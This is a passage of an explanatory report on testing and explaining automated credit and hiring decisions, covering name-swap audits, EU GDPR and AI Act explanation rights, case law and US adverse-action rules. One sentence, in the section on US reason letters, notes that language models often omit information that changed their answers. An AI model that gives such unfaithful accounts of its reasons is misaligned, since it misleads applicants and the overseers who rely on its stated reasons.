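When the output is random, a single changed result proves very little. The eight prompts in Macar and colleagues' résumé study led to an interview 46% of the time on average. At that rate, nearly half of all rejections would turn into interviews on a rerun with the same name. The auditor therefore has to run the résumé many times under each name and compare the interview rates. A standard approximation for the number of runs needed per name is:

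n ≈ 7.85 × [ p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) ] / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the true interview rates under the two names. The factor 7.85 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the rates are equal.

| True interview rates | Runs needed per name |
|---|---|
| 30% and 70% | about 21 |
| 40% and 60% | about 95 |
| 45% and 55% | about 390 |
| 47.5% and 52.5% | about 1,570 |

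Researchers can use fewer runs because they combine results from many questions. Macar and colleagues ran each question 100 times with a cue and 100 times without, and treated the cue as effective if it raised the cued answer's share by more than 10 percentage points. If the model gives an answer half the time with or without the cue, chance alone would produce such a rise in about 7% of tests. Zhou and colleagues' four reruns are even less conclusive for a single case, because an answer that the model gives half the time has a 31% chance of appearing at most once in four reruns.

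Suppose the auditor runs the résumé 400 times under each name and gets 180 interviews (45%) under the applicant's own name and 224 (56%) under the other. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 4 to 18 percentage points. This is good evidence that her name lowered her chances, but much weaker evidence that it caused the rejection she actually received, because using the other name reduces rejections by only a fifth, from 220 to 176.

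The auditor should also try several names for each group. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that changing only the name altered individual scores, mainly at the extremes, even when the average gaps between groups had disappeared. If results differ as much between names that suggest the same race and sex as between names that suggest different ones, the test shows that the model is arbitrary, but not that it favours a group.

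## Explanations owed to individuals under EU law

Someone refused because of a model's output can rarely run the model again under another name, but if she lives in the EU, she can demand an explanation from the organisation that used it. The main right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adds a second right, which is of little use before December 2027. Two directives due to apply by late 2026 add rights for borrowers and for people who work through apps. The GDPR requires a true account of what was done with the person's data, but none of these laws specifies a test for whether an explanation is accurate.

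### Articles 13 to 15 and 22 of the GDPR

Under the GDPR, a controller is an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A controller that uses automated decision-making must give the people affected "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell them the significance and likely consequences of the decision-making. It must do this without being asked, under Article 13 if the data came from the person herself and under Article 14 if it came from elsewhere, such as a credit agency. Article 15 lets her request the same information and a copy of her data, and the controller normally has a month to answer.

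A notice under Article 13 usually reaches the applicant before the bank has made a decision, so it can only describe the scoring in general terms. She can make a request under Article 15 after a refusal and ask about her own case, which makes the request much more useful in a dispute.

Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A controller may make such decisions if a contract requires it, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision.

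The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, not in the article. Recitals are introductory text that helps courts interpret the law but doesn't create rights by itself. Lawyers therefore disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gave anyone a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in 2025 that it does.

### When a credit score counts as the decision

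Many lenders buy a score from a credit agency and then make the decision themselves. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

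The German court hearing the case saw that this argument could leave her without an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA wouldn't owe one because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. The law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the prohibition applies even if the person never invokes it. An agency like SCHUFA must therefore fall under one of the three exceptions, and it must provide the explanation itself.

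Whether a lender drew strongly on a score is a question of fact, which the CJEU left to the German court, according to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*. An explanation of the score can't answer that question, because it depends on what the lender's staff did with the score. The lender's records are better evidence. If the lender refused 98 of the last 100 applicants who scored below some level, its staff probably just followed the score. The lender has a much better argument that its staff decided if it approved 40 of those applicants and the files show why.

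Article 22 still applies to a decision if a human merely confirms the machine's proposal. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), two Austrian lawyers writing for the social affairs ministry, explain that the reviewer needs both the training and the authority to depart from the proposal. They add that a common reading before SCHUFA was that a genuine review of each case was enough to avoid Article 22, even if the reviewer tended to trust the machine too much.

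### The Uber and Ola rulings

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the evidence. The court found that Uber had not shown that this review was more than symbolic, so it treated the closures as automated decisions. It also treated some of the systems that allocated and priced rides, as well as Ola's fraud scores and automatic pay deductions, as automated decision-making.

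The court ordered the companies to explain the main factors behind these decisions and rejected their argument that trade secrets justified withholding this information. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not properly explained two of the account closures. By then the penalties had reached €584,000.

The Amsterdam court in effect made the company prove that humans had taken part. This is sensible, because a driver can't know who looked at his file, for how long or with what instructions. It also means that a company can't avoid the duty to explain just by naming a reviewer on paper.

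### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The leading case on what an explanation must contain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and gave her a score that showed very good credit standing. This explained a good result, but CK had been refused because of the agency's assessment. In October 2019 an Austrian court held that the agency owed her more information. The agency provided nothing further, and the Vienna city authorities, who had to enforce the judgment, decided that it had already done enough. CK went to court again.

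A customer learns very little from being told that the factors in her score are weighted equally, even if it is true. If the factors are age, address and sex, she still doesn't know which ages or addresses lower the score, what values the agency gave hers, or which of the three counted most against her.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the agency had to disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as date of birth, address and sex
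- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. With all this, CK could have recalculated her score and checked whether the formula fitted other people's results. The Vienna court thought that anyone would need all of this information to verify what the agency said, and feared that a controller could otherwise provide incorrect information.

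The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result, but it didn't adopt the expert's list. The controller must explain concisely and intelligibly the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, even if the calculation is complicated. The person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used and, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them.

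However, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough on its own. The court reasoned that people need the explanation to contest the decision, and most people couldn't do that with only a formula. It suggested that telling CK how far different data would have changed the result could be clear enough.

The court also said that if the agency had withheld the profile it actually sent to the phone operator, CK could obtain it under her ordinary right of access. If that profile and the one she had received gave different results, the agency had to explain the difference.

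The word "actually" is the most important part of the judgment for anyone using an explanation as evidence, because it means the explanation must describe the calculation that took place. A sensible account of why a lender might refuse such a customer wouldn't be enough, nor would an accurate account of a different model.

But the duty to give a true explanation doesn't include a duty to prove that it is true. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to check it. The CJEU replied that she could check her personal data through the right of access, and said nothing comparable about the explanation. Access to personal data reveals that a bank recorded the wrong debt ratio, but not that it misdescribed how its model used a correct one.

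A regulator could fill part of this gap with Article 5 of the GDPR, which requires a controller to use data transparently and to be able to demonstrate that it does. This is a good basis for asking a bank how it tested its explanation software, although the CJEU didn't make this argument in CK's case.

The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves national courts to decide each case, but its interpretation binds other courts in similar cases. Regulators can also fine companies that don't explain their automated decisions. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000. The company had automatically refused credit card applications from customers with good credit, then failed to explain the refusals properly when the customers asked.

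### Would a SHAP list, a counterfactual or a scorecard be enough?

The loan applicant from earlier scored 560 on the bank's scorecard and needed 600. She lost points for high debt, for a short credit history and for having both. Suppose she lives in the EU and asks for an explanation under Article 15.

The bank might send her a SHAP list showing that high debt lowered her score by 85 points and short history by 55. The list alone would probably not be enough. It omits the cut-off and the comparison with a faultless applicant, and it splits the joint penalty between the two features, so she can't see that there was one. If the model had many features and the bank listed only the top three, she also couldn't tell which of her other data the bank had used.

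A complete list can mislead her about that too. Someone with high debt and a long credit history would get a share of 0 for credit history, because her history matches the baseline. The model still used that field, and a short history would have lowered her score by another 80 points. The opposite error is also possible. With conditional filling-in, the software gave a large share to a postcode that the scorecard doesn't use. A bank that reported this as a use of her postcode would not be describing the procedure "actually applied".

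The counterfactual is the safest of the three in that the CJEU itself suggested it. The bank could write, "With a lower debt ratio you would have scored 670 and received the loan." She can understand this, and an auditor can easily check it. But the CJEU said only that a national court could find such information sufficient in a case like CK's. It also required that people be able to understand which of their data the controller used. This letter doesn't mention credit history, although a longer history would also have won her the loan.

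A better letter would give the result of changing each feature alone and of changing the important combinations. A list of single changes would miss a penalty triggered by either of two features, like the earlier one for a missed payment or a court judgment.

The letter should also cover things CK can't change, such as her age and sex, which were in her data. Designers of counterfactual software often restrict its search to features a person can act on, such as savings, to give useful advice. But if a different age or sex would have got CK the contract, she needed to know that to contest the refusal.

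The scorecard itself would be the best explanation. The bank can state the whole rule in one sentence, show how it gives 560, and add that she needed 600. The CJEU held that merely communicating a complex formula is not enough, but this formula is simple. If it had 40 features and many joint penalties, the bank would have to summarise the rule and apply it to her case. SCHUFA moved towards a simpler scorecard in 2025, when it announced a new score that adds up points for 12 criteria so that consumers can follow the calculation.

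A simple formula satisfies the judgment only if the bank used that formula. LIME's formula for this applicant gives 562 points, close to 560, but it is an approximation, and the bank would have to describe it as one. A language model's own statement of its reasons would be even harder to defend.

These examples suggest a minimum check that a court could apply without much expertise. Anyone who claims to have described the procedure should be able to follow that description and get the actual result. Dun & Bradstreet's account fails this check because it led to a very good rating for a customer whom the real assessment had marked down.

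Explaining a decision is still difficult in practice when an agency calculates the score and another company sets the cut-off. The agency knows how a different address would have changed CK's score, and the phone operator knows what score it would have accepted. CK may need information from both to find out whether a different address would have got her the contract.

### Trade secrets

Lenders are reluctant to publish their scorecards because competitors could copy them and applicants could learn which answers to give. The GDPR takes this interest in secrecy into account, but the CJEU held that it can't justify refusing all information. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

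Courts have to weigh a person's right of access against trade secrets case by case. Austria had a law that, as a rule, denied people access to their data where it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that national courts can't apply such a rule. A court might, for example, read the full formula and a list of other customers' scores itself, then let the applicant see only the factors, her own values and several counterfactuals.

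The procedure lets the court verify the explanation as well as protect the secret. The court could ask an expert to run the disputed application through the original model and compare the result with what the bank told the applicant. The expert would also need the bank's records from the time of the refusal. The CJEU did not require such a test and left open what the court or authority should test.

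A bank that sends a short, confident letter and never mentions trade secrets might therefore face less scrutiny than one that claims secrecy. The applicant can still complain to the data protection authority, which can demand any information it needs for its work. But she needs a reason to doubt the letter, and CK had one only because the agency's good score obviously contradicted the refusal.

### Who owes what under the AI Act

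The AI Act sets separate duties for providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, and for deployers, who use it. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring model is both. The duties below concern high-risk systems, most of which the Act lists in Annex III. The list includes systems for scoring people's credit, selecting job applicants, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding who gets public benefits.

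| Article | Who owes it | To whom | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Provider | Authorities and official assessors | Technical documentation, including the system's logic, design choices and test results |
| 12 | Provider | Whoever later has to trace a problem | A system that automatically logs events while it runs |
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | Instructions that let the deployer interpret the output, with the system's accuracy and any features that help explain its output |
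| 26 | Deployer | People affected, and workers | Notice that the deployer uses the system; also human oversight and at least six months of logs |
| 86 | Deployer | Person affected by a decision | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The Act requires providers to test and declare how accurate a system is, but it sets no similar requirement for explanations. A provider could publish the error rate of a credit model with SHAP built in, and a bank that buys the model could give applicants the SHAP output, without anyone having tested whether the explanations match the model. Article 13 mentions explanation features only "where applicable", so a provider may not have to include any.

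Arguably, "meaningful" already implies accuracy, because Recital 171 states that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and a false explanation can't do that. This argument is convincing, but it leaves the court to decide how to test accuracy and how much error is acceptable.

The applicant also can't demand the technical documentation, where a provider would record any tests of its explanations. Bodies that enforce equality law may be able to get it, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets them request it through the market surveillance authority. Some of this documentation may lack detail. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million can now use a simplified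 form.

According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, the European Parliament added Article 86 late in the negotiations, and neither the Commission's draft nor the member states' version had anything like it. They describe the article as the only true individual right in an Act that otherwise resembles product safety law.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions made "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Recital 171 of the AI Act narrows Article 86 a little, to decisions based mainly on the output. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that Article 86 must reach further than the GDPR, or it would add nothing. In their view, it includes any use of the output that could substantially influence the result. A loan officer who studies a model's score, reads the file and then refuses the applicant might therefore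 owe no explanation under Article 22 but have to explain the model's role under Article 86.

Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already gives the person this right. Wendehorst and Dorffner observe that the SCHUFA ruling had removed much of the need for the article by bringing more decisions under the GDPR.

A system listed in Annex III of the AI Act isn't high-risk if it only does a minor task that doesn't substantially influence decisions. Wendehorst and Dorffner think that Article 86 doesn't apply when the provider has correctly classified a system this way, but that a deployer can't avoid the article by claiming that it used a high-risk system only for minor tasks. The exception doesn't cover credit scoring, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. A scorecard whose rules people wrote entirely by hand may not count as AI, in which case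 the GDPR would still apply but the Act would not.

### What the 2026 delay does to Article 86

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 11, 12, 13 and 26. Those sections will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

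The regulation neither amends nor postpones Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so the article has applied since 2 August 2026, along with most of the rest of the Act. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines them, is in one of the postponed sections. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides for national officials, concludes that provisions like Article 86 may already apply but have no practical effect, because no system yet counts as high-risk.

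The slides don't bind any court, and they concern the Commission's original proposal, which had a more flexible timetable. Someone who wanted an explanation now could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that nobody needs Article 6 to see that credit scoring is on that list.

The final text contains a better argument for the Commission's conclusion. For a high-risk system that was on the market or in use before the Chapter III date of December 2027, the amended Article 111(2) applies the Act to operators only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. "Operators" includes deployers, and the rule makes an exception for the prohibited practices in Article 5 but not for Article 86. A bank that uses a scoring system in December 2026 therefore doesn't yet owe its applicants an explanation under Article 86, even if a court accepts that the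 system is high-risk.

Under the same rule, if the bank never significantly changes the system's design, Article 86 won't apply to it even after December 2027. According to the recitals, the exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. A supplier could therefore sell a scoring system to one bank in November 2027 and keep selling the unchanged design to others for years. Public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but private companies have none. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* calls this a structural gap in the law.

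The size of the gap will depend on what counts as a significant change. Lenders regularly retrain their models on new data, which can alter the main reason for a refusal without altering the software's design. If courts treat retraining as routine maintenance, a bank could replace every parameter in its model and still rely on the exemption.

Enforcement is also incomplete. When the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the Act's progress in 2026, only a few countries, including Ireland and Italy, had told the Commission which authority would act as their contact point.

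### Harmonised standards

EU product laws often state a goal and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. An accuracy test for explanations might therefore belong in the standards for the AI Act.

The Parliament and Council gave the delay in preparing standards as one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. The European Commission had requested standards in 2023 and 2025 and promised guidelines to cover the gap. In May 2026 it published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. It also stressed that the standards are voluntary, so a provider may show compliance in another way.

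Even complete standards may not help someone who doubts an explanation. The presumption of conformity covers the technical requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13's rule that deployers must be able to interpret the output, but not the right to an explanation in Article 86. A standard could specify how providers should test their explanation features, and a court would probably be interested in the results, but a bank couldn't cite the standard as proof that its letter to an applicant was accurate.

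### Borrowers and platform workers

The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) partly makes up for the delay to Article 86. Member states had to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing of personal data, she can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

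This directive requires an explanation when a credit assessment "involves" automated processing. If a loan officer reads a score and then decides for himself, the decision is probably outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the bank still owes the consumer an explanation under the directive. She doesn't have to prove that the score determined the decision. If the lender refuses her credit, it must also tell her that it used automated processing and how she can contest the result.

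The directive doesn't cover mortgages or most loans above €100,000, and a monthly phone contract like CK's generally isn't credit. It also doesn't define what makes an explanation accurate. The recitals mention the main variables, so a lender might try to comply with a SHAP list. A consumer whose refusal was fully automated could still insist on the stricter standard in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) gives more detailed rights to people who find work through apps, such as Uber drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Platforms must tell workers the main parameters of their automated systems and how important each one is. A worker can demand an explanation of any significant decision that such a system made or supported. If the platform restricts or closes an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day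 the decision takes effect.

The worker can then ask for a review and must receive a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks. The platform must provide a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the decision, and only a human may decide to close an account. In a case like the Amsterdam ones, drivers could get an explanation without first having to show that Uber's review was symbolic. Whether the review was symbolic would still matter, because the directive itself requires a real one.

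Directives take effect through national law, and a consumer or driver generally can't enforce one directly against a private company. If their country has missed the deadline for passing that law, they may have to rely on the GDPR until it does.

No equivalent directive covers job applicants or insurance customers. If a recruiter reads a model's ranking and makes up her own mind, a rejected applicant can ask for his data, including any score, but may have no right to an explanation of the ranking until Article 86 takes effect.

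### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR and the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR would become a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. Lenders would find it easier to justify fully automated refusals, but applicants would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

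The proposal would also let a controller refuse an access request if the person is abusing the right for purposes other than protecting her data. This may matter more to people who need evidence, because companies could argue that it covers someone who requests an explanation to prepare a lawsuit over a refused loan or, under the EU's Product Liability Directive, over a defective system. She could answer that the CJEU regards contesting an automated decision as the main purpose of the explanation.

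Regulation 2026/1744 makes none of these changes. It amends the AI Act and the EU's rules on aviation safety and machinery, but not the GDPR. Unless the Parliament and Council adopt the separate proposal, Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR keep the wording that the CJEU interpreted in *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet*.

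## Reasons for refusing credit under US law

US lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, even if nobody disputes the refusal. The main duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, age and religion. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds duties when a lender relies on outside information, such as a credit report. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules under ECOA, and an official commentary on it. The commentary goes further than EU law in naming baselines that a lender may use to pick its main reasons.

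The duty covers more than outright refusals. The Federal Reserve describes an adverse action as a denial or withdrawal of credit, a change to the terms of existing credit, or a refusal to lend in substantially the amount or on substantially the terms requested. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. The notice must either state the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant they can ask for them. The applicant then has 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to answer.

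A lender that gives reasons only on request may work them out almost three months after it sent the refusal notice, so it needs to keep the model and baseline data it used for the applicant. A business with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give its reasons orally, in which case an auditor has no letter to check.

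### From the score to the letter

The applicant in the loan example scored 560 and needed 600. The bank can't simply tell her that, because Regulation B treats a statement that someone failed to reach the qualifying score as insufficient. A bank that uses explanation software typically gets from the score to the letter in these steps:

1. The model produces the score, and the bank compares it with the cut-off.
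2. The software compares the applicant with a baseline and gives each feature a share of the gap.
3. The bank groups related features and adds up their shares.
4. A table matches each group with a reason code, which stands for a standard phrase such as "length of credit history".
5. The letter lists the phrases for the groups that lowered the score most.

Each step can change the reasons. Suppose a larger model takes 45 points off for debt, 30 for a short history, and 20 each for payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late. If the bank ranks these features separately, debt and short history come first. If it groups the late payments, they total 60 points and become the main reason. Grouping can also hide a reason. If one income feature lowers an applicant's score by 40 points and another raises it by 30, the income group shows a loss of only 10 points and may be left out of the letter.

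The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and it forbids a lender to leave out any factor that was a principal reason. A lender with an accurate attribution can still fail this requirement if the table in step 4 matches a feature with the wrong phrase. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason for the refusal, the bank has to say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The commentary doesn't settle how finely a lender should divide its features.

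The commentary sets no minimum number of reasons, but describes more than four as unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived there too briefly. She could guess that, but she couldn't tell from "number of accounts" whether she has too many or too few. The letter also needn't mention the cut-off or the joint penalty for high debt and a short history. The EU's Court of Justice requires more, since a person there must be able to understand how the lender used her data.

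The reasons must also come from the stage that the applicant failed. If she passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses her, the letter must give the factors the officer reviewed, even if the score used some of them too. If her score falls in a middle band and the officer refuses her after a review, the reasons must come from both stages. A bank that automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy must name the bankruptcy. An expert can therefore recalculate the Shapley values for an applicant's score correctly and still not know whether the letter was accurate, because the score may not have decided the case.

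The same accuracy rule would apply if a bank asked a language model to assess an application and write the reasons. Such models often leave out information that changed their answers, so the bank would need to test the reasons before putting them in a letter.

### The baselines that the commentary accepts

The commentary to Regulation B describes two acceptable methods for choosing the principal reasons behind a score. In one, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who scored "at or slightly above the minimum passing score". In the other, it uses the average for all applicants instead. The lender may also use any other method "that produces results substantially similar to either of these methods".

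This wording suits a scorecard that only adds up points, because each feature has its own points. On such a scorecard, both methods give the same shares as Shapley values that use the same group as their baseline. The commentary is harder to apply to the bank's formula, because the bank must first divide the 50-point joint penalty. The table below divides it using Shapley values. The approved applicants closest to the cut-off have high debt and a long history, and score 640.

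| Comparison | High debt | Short history | Main reason | Under the commentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants at 640 | 0 | −80 | History | Accepted |
| All applicants, if 80% have high debt | −17.5 | −67.5 | History | Accepted |
| All applicants, if 10% have high debt | −79 | −52 | Debt | Accepted |
| A faultless applicant at 700 | −85 | −55 | Debt | Accepted only if the results are substantially similar |

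In the rows for all applicants, 10% have a short credit history. If 80% have high debt, both accepted methods rank credit history first. If only 10% have high debt, the two methods give different results, so the bank can change its main reason by switching methods.

Whether the bank can use the faultless baseline, which compares every applicant with an ideal one, depends on who applies. If few applicants have high debt, this baseline gives almost the same shares as a comparison with all applicants, so the bank has a good case that the results are substantially similar. Where high debt is common, the baseline reverses the order that both accepted methods give. Explanation software that uses it could therefore comply at one bank but not at another, even if both use the same model.

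When a model has hundreds of features and the letter has room for four reasons, the baseline determines which reasons the applicant sees. With only two features, the bank could reasonably reply that its letter has room for both reasons and that the commentary doesn't require it to list them in order.

The bank also has some freedom to decide who counts as "slightly above" the pass mark. Suppose 10% of applicants have high debt and 10% have a short history, independently. Then equal numbers of people score 640, with only high debt, and 670, with only a short history. If the bank counts both groups as borderline and averages the comparisons, the shares are −55 for debt and −40 for history. Debt is now the main reason, although its share was zero when the bank made the comparison only with people at 640.

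Comparing a rejected applicant with people who narrowly got a loan shows what set her apart from them, which is probably what she wants to know. But in this example, the comparison can produce a letter that mentions only her credit history. Paying off her debts would raise her score by 110 points and win her the loan, while a longer history would add 80 points and take years. She could argue that the bank left out a principal reason. The bank could answer that people with equally high debt do get loans, so debt didn't set her apart. The commentary supports the bank's choice of comparison, but a letter that named both features would be more useful and would avoid the argument.

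### The second list of reasons

A refusal letter may contain two lists of reasons. Under the FCRA, a lender must disclose when it relied on information from outside its own files and the application. If it used a credit score, it must give the applicant that score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent enquiries about her credit is one of them.

These factors explain the credit score, but ECOA requires the lender to give the reasons for its decision. According to the commentary, a lender can't meet that duty by listing the key factors or by saying that it used a credit report. If it refused someone because her report showed unpaid debts, it has to give the unpaid debts as a reason.

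The two lists can differ and both be accurate. A credit agency might have marked the applicant down for opening several new accounts, while the bank refused her because its own model gave her a low score for her debt ratio. An expert challenging the bank's reasons should therefore test the bank's model rather than the agency's score. If the bank's model uses the agency's score as a feature, the expert may need access to both.

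### What FinRegLab and Stanford tested

Lenders need to know whether the software behind these letters picks the right features. Blattner, Stark and colleagues tested this in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) for FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, working with researchers from Stanford. At the time, they knew of no other independent public evaluation of such tools in consumer lending. The funders included JPMorgan Chase and the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth.

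Seven companies took part: Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Each applied its own tools to the same four models, and the researchers also ran a set of open-source tools. The models were a logistic regression, a small neural network with few features, a tree-based model and a large neural network with hundreds of features. Four of the companies also supplied their own models. The data came from a credit bureau and covered a representative sample of US consumers from 2009 to 2017.

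The researchers judged the tools on three qualities:

- Fidelity, their term for faithfulness, meant that a tool reliably found features related to the model's decision.
- Consistency meant that different tools found the same features for the same model.
- Usability meant that the information helped someone do a particular job, such as advising a consumer on how to improve her chances.

The researchers had no list of true reasons to check the tools' explanations against, so they tested fidelity by comparison. In one test, they improved an applicant's values on the features a tool had named and measured how far her predicted risk of default fell. They compared this with the effect of changing randomly chosen features, or features closely correlated with the named ones. In another, they checked whether other applicants who resembled her on the named features were also likely to be refused.

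Some tools in the study did well on both tests, but others did no better than a random choice of features. A lender can therefore buy a commercial product and still send refused applicants reasons of little value. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider for complex models, and no tool was best at every task.

The first test measures whether changing the named features would help the applicant, which is slightly different from what the commentary requires of a lender. In the loan example, a letter that follows the borderline comparison names only credit history, and correcting that would add 80 points. Correcting one of the two features at random would add 95 on average. The letter would therefore do worse than chance on a test like this one, even though it follows a method that the CFPB accepts. A lender should check that the test and the letter use the same comparison before treating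 a good fidelity result as proof of compliance or a poor one as proof of a violation.

The tools with high fidelity mostly agreed with each other. Much of their remaining disagreement about complex models disappeared when the researchers grouped related features. A complex model might treat mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late as separate features, so two tools could name different features that both describe late mortgage payments. This supports using broader reason codes, provided the bank groups features before it sees which grouping suits it.

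Pratama and Tseng's 2026 credit study is less reassuring. SHAP and LIME disagreed about how much owning a home mattered, and grouping late-payment features wouldn't remove that kind of disagreement. But the study compared only average rankings, while Blattner and colleagues also looked at individual refusals.

In the 2023 study, the researchers could not test how well the tools' results translated into the reason codes used in refusal letters, because the credit bureau had required them to hide the descriptions of some features. The models had also gone through less testing and revision than a lender's own would. Because the true reasons were unknown, the researchers could compare the tools only with each other and with simple benchmarks, and could not measure how often the tools identified the right reason. To measure an error rate, a lender would also have to test the tools on models with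 planted reasons.

### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB once warned lenders more explicitly about complex models. Under its Circular 2022-03, lenders had to give specific reasons even if their model was too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately, according to *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2023) addressed whether lenders could rely on the checklist of reasons on its sample forms when none of those reasons was accurate or specific.

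Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

Withdrawing the circulars didn't change the duty to give reasons, because they only interpreted it. Regulation B makes no exception for complex models, and its commentary still requires the stated reasons to be accurate. If a bank refuses someone because of her spending patterns but ticks "insufficient income" as the nearest phrase on the form, it hasn't accurately described what its model scored. A lender that can't identify the main reasons for its model's score can't comply either. Borrowers can no longer cite the circulars as official support for these points and now have to argue from the regulation itself.

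### The end of disparate impact in Regulation B

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule that changed a different part of Regulation B. Since 1977 the regulation had recognised disparate-impact claims, under the name "effects test". A lender could defend a disputed practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that a less harmful practice couldn't meet as well. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed this test and added a statement that ECOA doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability. The change took effect on 21 July 2026.

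The rule also restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups and narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, but it didn't change the duty to give reasons. The National Consumer Law Center's article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists adverse action notices among the provisions the CFPB left unchanged.

A lender can still break the law by using a neutral feature as a stand-in for race or sex. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by another law firm, this is illegal if the lender designed or applied the feature intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic.

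The change affects what evidence an applicant needs. In the earlier postcode example, the bank's use of credit history led it to refuse 80% of applicants from certain areas and nobody elsewhere. If most people in those areas belonged to one ethnic group, these refusal rates could have supported a disparate-impact claim under the old rule, and the bank would then have had to justify using credit history. Under the new rule, the applicant has to show that the bank chose credit history to disadvantage that group, which takes evidence from the bank's own records.

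The refusal letter would be the same in either case. It could accurately cite "length of credit history" without showing her the difference between areas.

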